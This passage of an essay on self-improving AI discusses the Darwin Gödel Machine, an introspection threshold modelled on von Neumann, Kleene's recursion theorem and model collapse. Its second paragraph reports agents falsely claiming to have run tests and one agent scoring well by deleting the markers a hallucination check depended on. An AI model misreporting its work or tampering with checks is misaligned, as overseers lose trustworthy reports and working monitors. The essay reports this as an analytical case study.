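| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents and evaluators | The procedure for changing evaluators | The current evaluators |

In the last row even the standard moves, but something still determines how it moves, as Ashby's argument requires.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also reproduced the fault that Ashby illustrated with the girl at the stove. Some of its agents claimed to have run tests they had not run. The researchers added a score to catch this, based on special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a high score by removing the markers. The selection process worked as designed, but the score no longer measured what the researchers cared about.

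### A threshold for introspection

Zhang and colleagues think that such systems lack a more basic ability, which is to simulate their own operation and aim changes at particular parts of themselves. They call this introspection and propose that a system needs it to cross a threshold for self-improvement. They model this threshold on von Neumann's threshold of complication for machines that build other machines.

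Kleene's recursion theorem can be used to construct a program that runs a copy of its own code inside a simulated computer and then modifies it. Such a program can provably make any change to itself, and under one definition of equivalence it matches the Gödel machine and inherits its guarantee of optimality. However, there is provably no general procedure for deciding whether a change is an improvement. For example, a change might first run an arbitrary computation and give better answers only if that computation finishes. Deciding whether such changes are improvements would mean solving the halting problem, which no program can do in general.

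They find only "quasi-introspection" in present language models. A model can comment on its own reasoning, but there is no evidence that it has full access to the weights that produce that reasoning. They present this as an assessment of the architecture, not a consequence of Kleene's theorem. Their evidence that self-improvement soon levels off is weaker, since much of it comes from work on models from 2023 and 2024.

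They also describe a separate danger, model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. Even a system with a perfect model of itself could suffer from it. Model collapse supports von Foerster's view that a self-organizing system has to take in order from outside, but it poses a problem for his measure. A collapsed model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly ordered, with an H of zero and an R of 1.

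The analogy with von Neumann is the least convincing part of the paper. His self-reproducing machine crosses the threshold without introspection in this sense, since it never simulates itself or works out which change would help. Its descendants can still become more complicated through copying errors, if their surroundings favour the useful ones. Introspection could make the search much shorter by ruling out changes that would never work, and given Ashby's figures, that might determine whether the search takes a few minutes or never finishes. But a faster search doesn't show that a system without introspection must stop improving.
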